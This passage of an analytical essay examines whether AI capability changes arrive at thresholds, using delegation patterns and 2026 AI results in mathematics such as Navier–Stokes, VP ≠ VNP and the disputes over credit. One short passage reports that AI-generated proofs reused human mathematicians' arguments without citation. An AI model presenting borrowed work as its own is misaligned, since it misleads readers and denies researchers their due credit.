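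If this account is right, occupations will change at different dates, starting with work that is slow to do and quick to check. Programming changed first, and people in security and game development reported turning points later in 2026. This order is only weak support for the account, because people noticed it after the changes had happened. Epoch's tasks are a better test because Epoch has already set fixed standards for them. Models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, so those tasks should become fully automatic before experimental design does.

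In Mertens and colleagues' data, models succeeded on 69% of text-based tasks in installation, maintenance and repair, but on 49.8% of legal ones. If success in both fields rises by about nine percentage points a year, legal work will reach any given success rate roughly two years later. Delegation of legal work could lag by more than that, since legal mistakes may do more harm and be harder to find.

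Another test is whether people stop delegating to agents when the price rises or checking takes longer. People whose agents have only just become worth using should stop, while people who save a lot of time should carry on. A better way of checking should increase delegation even if the model stays the same. If there was an overhang, fewer people should go back to working without agents, because those who have already learned to use them don't have to learn again.

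The threshold account would be hard to defend if occupations that differ greatly in how much effort checking takes all changed in the same month, or if people regularly switched while agents were still slowing them down. METR's first trial is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. If a mistaken belief that agents save time is enough to make people delegate, a sudden change in practice could reflect a change in what people believe about agents rather than a threshold in usefulness.

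## AI results in mathematics in 2026 as a test of the claim

People's beliefs about AI matter less in mathematics than in most work, because a proof is either valid or not and a computer can check it line by line. Famous open problems also set a fixed standard, so if mathematicians have failed to solve a problem for fifty years, more lenient judging can't explain its solution. AI systems solved several such problems in the autumn of 2026, so mathematics provides the strongest case for a break.

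### From the olympiad to open problems

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the olympiad's president said the organisers could not validate the AI companies' methods, including how much computation they used and whether people had helped. Others pointed out that a research problem can take nine years rather than the olympiad's nine hours.

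That September, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas, got help from GPT-5 with a problem in quantum computing. The model made mistakes, he explained them, and after a few rounds it gave him what he needed. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that AI "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" but that it could get a researcher unstuck.

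A month later, OpenAI said GPT-5 had solved ten problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to ZURB, the claim was discredited within days, after Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of the problems, checked it. Feedbagel's *16 Mathematicians Warn AI Advances Pose a Threat to the Discipline* summarizes an account by the Fields medallist Terence Tao that AI tools later solved one Erdős problem, number 728, on their own.

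Harder results followed every few months. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have AI answer ten research questions that were unlikely to be in its training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) compared the olympiad to entering an ambitious university course and First Proof to finishing graduate school. In May, Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, judged that a result ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had found in under two hours was worthy of a chapter in a doctoral thesis, according to Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026). Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* reports that the same model solved Erdős's unit distance problem, a central question in geometry since 1946.

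In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial transformation can be reversed. In August, an internal OpenAI model solved ten more open problems. The tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) cost about $2,000, according to *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026). This time the proofs were in Lean, a programming language in which a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows. Bloom called the proofs "big news".

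### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, even though viscosity tends to smooth it out. The question became one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Proving any one of four statements settles the official version. In statements A and B, the flow always stays smooth, and in C and D, it can break down under a smooth outside force.

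On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite. Near the breakdown, terms such as acceleration and pressure become enormous, and the hard part was making them cancel precisely enough to keep the outside force smooth.

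On 1 September, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of them. Separate groups of agents tried to prove and to disprove the Navier–Stokes conjecture. OpenAI also gave the agents easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved one version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours.

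The company then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. During the effort, it switched to a further-trained version of the model. It also used its coding tool, Codex, to pass the best ideas between groups. The successful group of about 10,000 agents finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. The work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

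The proof does not cover a fluid with no outside force acting on it.

### VP ≠ VNP

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in a day than in the previous three decades. Other results that autumn include proofs of the unique games conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, and a proof that at least six colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour.

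VP ≠ VNP, proved on 23 November, concerns two calculations that look almost the same. For a square table of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*:

*determinant = ad − bc*

*permanent = ad + bc*

For a table with *n* rows, both definitions combine *n*! products, which is more than two quintillion for 20 rows. A shortcut that relies on the minus signs computes the determinant in a few thousand steps at that size. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps, or roughly a million for 20 rows, and each extra row doubles the work.

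In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no efficient shortcut. More exactly, if a procedure uses only additions and multiplications, the number it needs must eventually exceed every fixed power of *n*. VP is the class of calculations that such procedures can do efficiently, and VNP is a class that includes the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof gives a minimum size of

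*2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))*

where *c* is a positive constant. The exponent on the right grows without limit, so the size eventually passes *n*², *n*¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power. But it grows very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, (log *n*)^(1/3) is about 2.2 for a thousand rows and 2.7 for a million. The true cost could therefore lie anywhere between this minimum and 2ⁿ.

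The proof divides the problem into two cases. One uses diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal research version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean code. Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation.

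OpenAI published its own proof about four hours later, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker lower bound, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) thought the two proofs used similar techniques. Two companies' systems solved the problem, so a single lucky run is an unlikely explanation.

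### A jump in the record, a threshold in the problems

Researchers have long measured progress in matrix multiplication on a single scale, so AI Impacts' formula for jumps applies to it. Multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^ω steps, and researchers have tried to lower the exponent ω since 1969.

| Date | Lowest exponent achieved |
|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.807 |
| 1990 | 2.376 |
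| August 2026 | 2.371 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 |

The October improvement would have taken about 16 years at the average rate since 1969, or about 1,000 years at the rate since 1990, a period when progress had nearly stopped. Both figures exceed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. In November, OpenAI proved that 2.25 cannot be improved.

That is a jump in knowledge about one problem, which doesn't require an equally large jump in AI. OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it attempted, so it must have attempted more than 3,700. Among that many, some were likely to have a record that hadn't improved for decades and then improved sharply in one step.

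The permanent is a similar case. Of the ten results in August, Aaronson (2026) was most excited by a proof that calculating the permanent takes at least about *n*² log log *n* operations. That bound barely improves on the obvious minimum of *n*², the number of entries in the table. Three and a half months later, the known minimum exceeded every fixed power of *n*.

The intermediate results are evidence against a single jump in capability. Over 14 months, AI went from school competitions to helping researchers, then to minor open problems, thesis-level work and major conjectures. OpenAI did report a "step change" in the model it began training on 28 August, but gave no scores to show how large the change was. As the model improved, spending per problem also rose more than 10,000-fold, from about $200 for each of the August problems to millions for Navier–Stokes.

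AI progress in mathematics has plausibly sped up, but the change is hard to measure because no common scale covers olympiad questions, thesis chapters and Millennium problems. Scores on Epoch's mathematics index rose faster with the arrival of reasoning models, but the index uses questions with known answers, so it cannot show how close a model is to solving an open problem. According to Aaronson, Epoch published a list of open problems as challenges for AI in early 2026.

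A threshold effect best explains why so many solutions arrived together. Most open problems count as unsolved until someone has a complete proof, so AI can improve steadily without much visible change and then become able to solve hundreds of problems of similar difficulty. Publication timing made the change look even more sudden. OpenAI's manuscript on the unique games conjecture is dated 23 September, but the company released it two weeks later with hundreds of others. By mid-September, Aaronson had heard that AI companies were holding back major solutions after the hostile response to Navier–Stokes.

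### What mathematicians expected

In January 2026, Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, expected a proof of the unique games conjecture in 10 to 20 years. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, puts the actual wait at seven months. The final result on matrix multiplication also surprised him. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), he had thought in October that either someone would soon beat 2.25 or nobody would for a while. It had never occurred to him that anyone would prove 2.25 optimal.

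Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs and verifying them. He admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years.

By spring, some experts foresaw a large change, but the known forecasts badly underestimated its speed. After First Proof, the mathematician Daniel Litt thought AI was very likely "bigger than the computer". eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) reports that on 3 September Tao described how a company might use vast computing power to solve Navier–Stokes in private while adding almost nothing to mathematics. OpenAI announced its solution five days later, but rumours of a breakthrough were already circulating, so Tao's post is weak evidence of long-range foresight.

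P versus NP is a test of the next forecast. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. VP ≠ VNP is only an algebraic counterpart. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), Fortnow tells readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon. He thinks the problem needs techniques that AI won't develop on its own.

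### Aaronson's reversal

In a 2009 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of taking superhuman AI seriously, Aaronson said he knew of no principle that ruled out such AI, but that it might be thousands of years away. He withdrew that view in *On being wrong about AI* in December 2023. He had changed his mind during the pandemic, when he saw evidence that generative AI was about to take off. He thought his mistake had been to demand proof only from people who predicted dramatic change.

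He went much further in response to the results of 2026. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, published on 15 September, Aaronson (2026) recalls that about twenty years earlier, sceptical computer scientists, himself included, said they would worry once AI started solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium ones. He applies that standard and concludes that the "Singularity", a period of runaway AI progress, "has already started". He no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem.

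A standard chosen in advance is a good defence against changes in the observer, including the AI effect, but Aaronson reconstructed this one from memory. His two September statements are firmer evidence. They show that within a year he went from thinking AI could help him when he was stuck to thinking it no longer needed him. He also describes the change as building over a decade rather than happening in one month. He heard the first "rumblings" when AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, and thinks they grew louder with language models and sped up in the summer of 2026.

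### Human groundwork and disputed credit

The Navier–Stokes proof built on the work of two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. By 2023 they had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough outside force. The remaining problem was to keep the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, calls the pair the heroes of the story.

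Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year extending this approach with several AI models, including OpenAI's. About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, they reported a breakdown of the Euler equations under a smooth force. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about them, though they had not solved Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from the work he and Alpöge did using its models.

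OpenAI recognises their priority on the Euler result and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their unpublished work. It also says that anonymised data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. Aaronson doubts that their chat logs made a meaningful difference, but wants to know what OpenAI knew about their work and when.

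The dispute bears on how much of the proof OpenAI's system found independently. Even a rumour helps, because it suggests that a problem is ready to be solved. But Buckmaster and Alpöge also relied heavily on AI, so language models were contributing to mathematics at this level whoever deserves the credit.

Other results followed human plans less closely. An established research programme aimed to separate the permanent from the determinant using algebraic geometry, but Anthropic's proof uses essentially none. For the plane-colouring problem, the previous best proof relied on a network of 1,581 points. OpenAI's proof instead shows that any colouring with five colours would imply a more regular one, which cannot exist. Mathematicians had studied similar colourings before but had not used them this way. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*,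 first assumed that OpenAI had searched for a larger network.

AI proofs can also hide what they owe to people. Two mathematicians recognised their own arguments, without citation, in the August proofs.

### Computing power and easy checking

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates that the Navier–Stokes proof cost several million dollars, while Aaronson estimates at least $15 million. If all ten thousand agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The actual total was lower because some agents ran for only part of that time. No human team could have worked this way, so the result is weak evidence of what one agent can do.

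Results that cost much less to produce are harder to dismiss. In November, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades. They wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra, a publicly available model, had generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers checked and simplified the proof.

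Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, which limits what these results imply for other work. Once a problem is stated correctly in Lean, a computer can quickly reject any number of bad proofs, so a system that fails more than nine times in ten can still be very useful. Automatic checking also gives developers a clear training signal. METR found that models did worse on tasks requiring judgement, where no such check exists.

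### Solving and understanding

On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that the aim of mathematics is understanding, and that solving problems is only a proxy for it. They warned that companies that treat famous problems as benchmarks can get better at solving them while harming the field. Critics complained that the letter made no clear demand. Aaronson endorsed it anyway because he wanted to preserve the values it described.

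The autumn's papers give the medallists' argument some support. A week after OpenAI's announcement, Aaronson thought probably nobody had yet read and understood its 166-page proof. Buckmaster said one of his papers with Alpöge could "only be described as AI slop", and apologised for releasing it before they had time to rewrite it. Gasarch reported that even experts found most of OpenAI's October papers hard to read.

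AI may help with understanding too. Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the unique games proof and got one. Gasarch expects people to read the proofs, fix them where necessary and write enlightening accounts of them, but he thinks this will take time.
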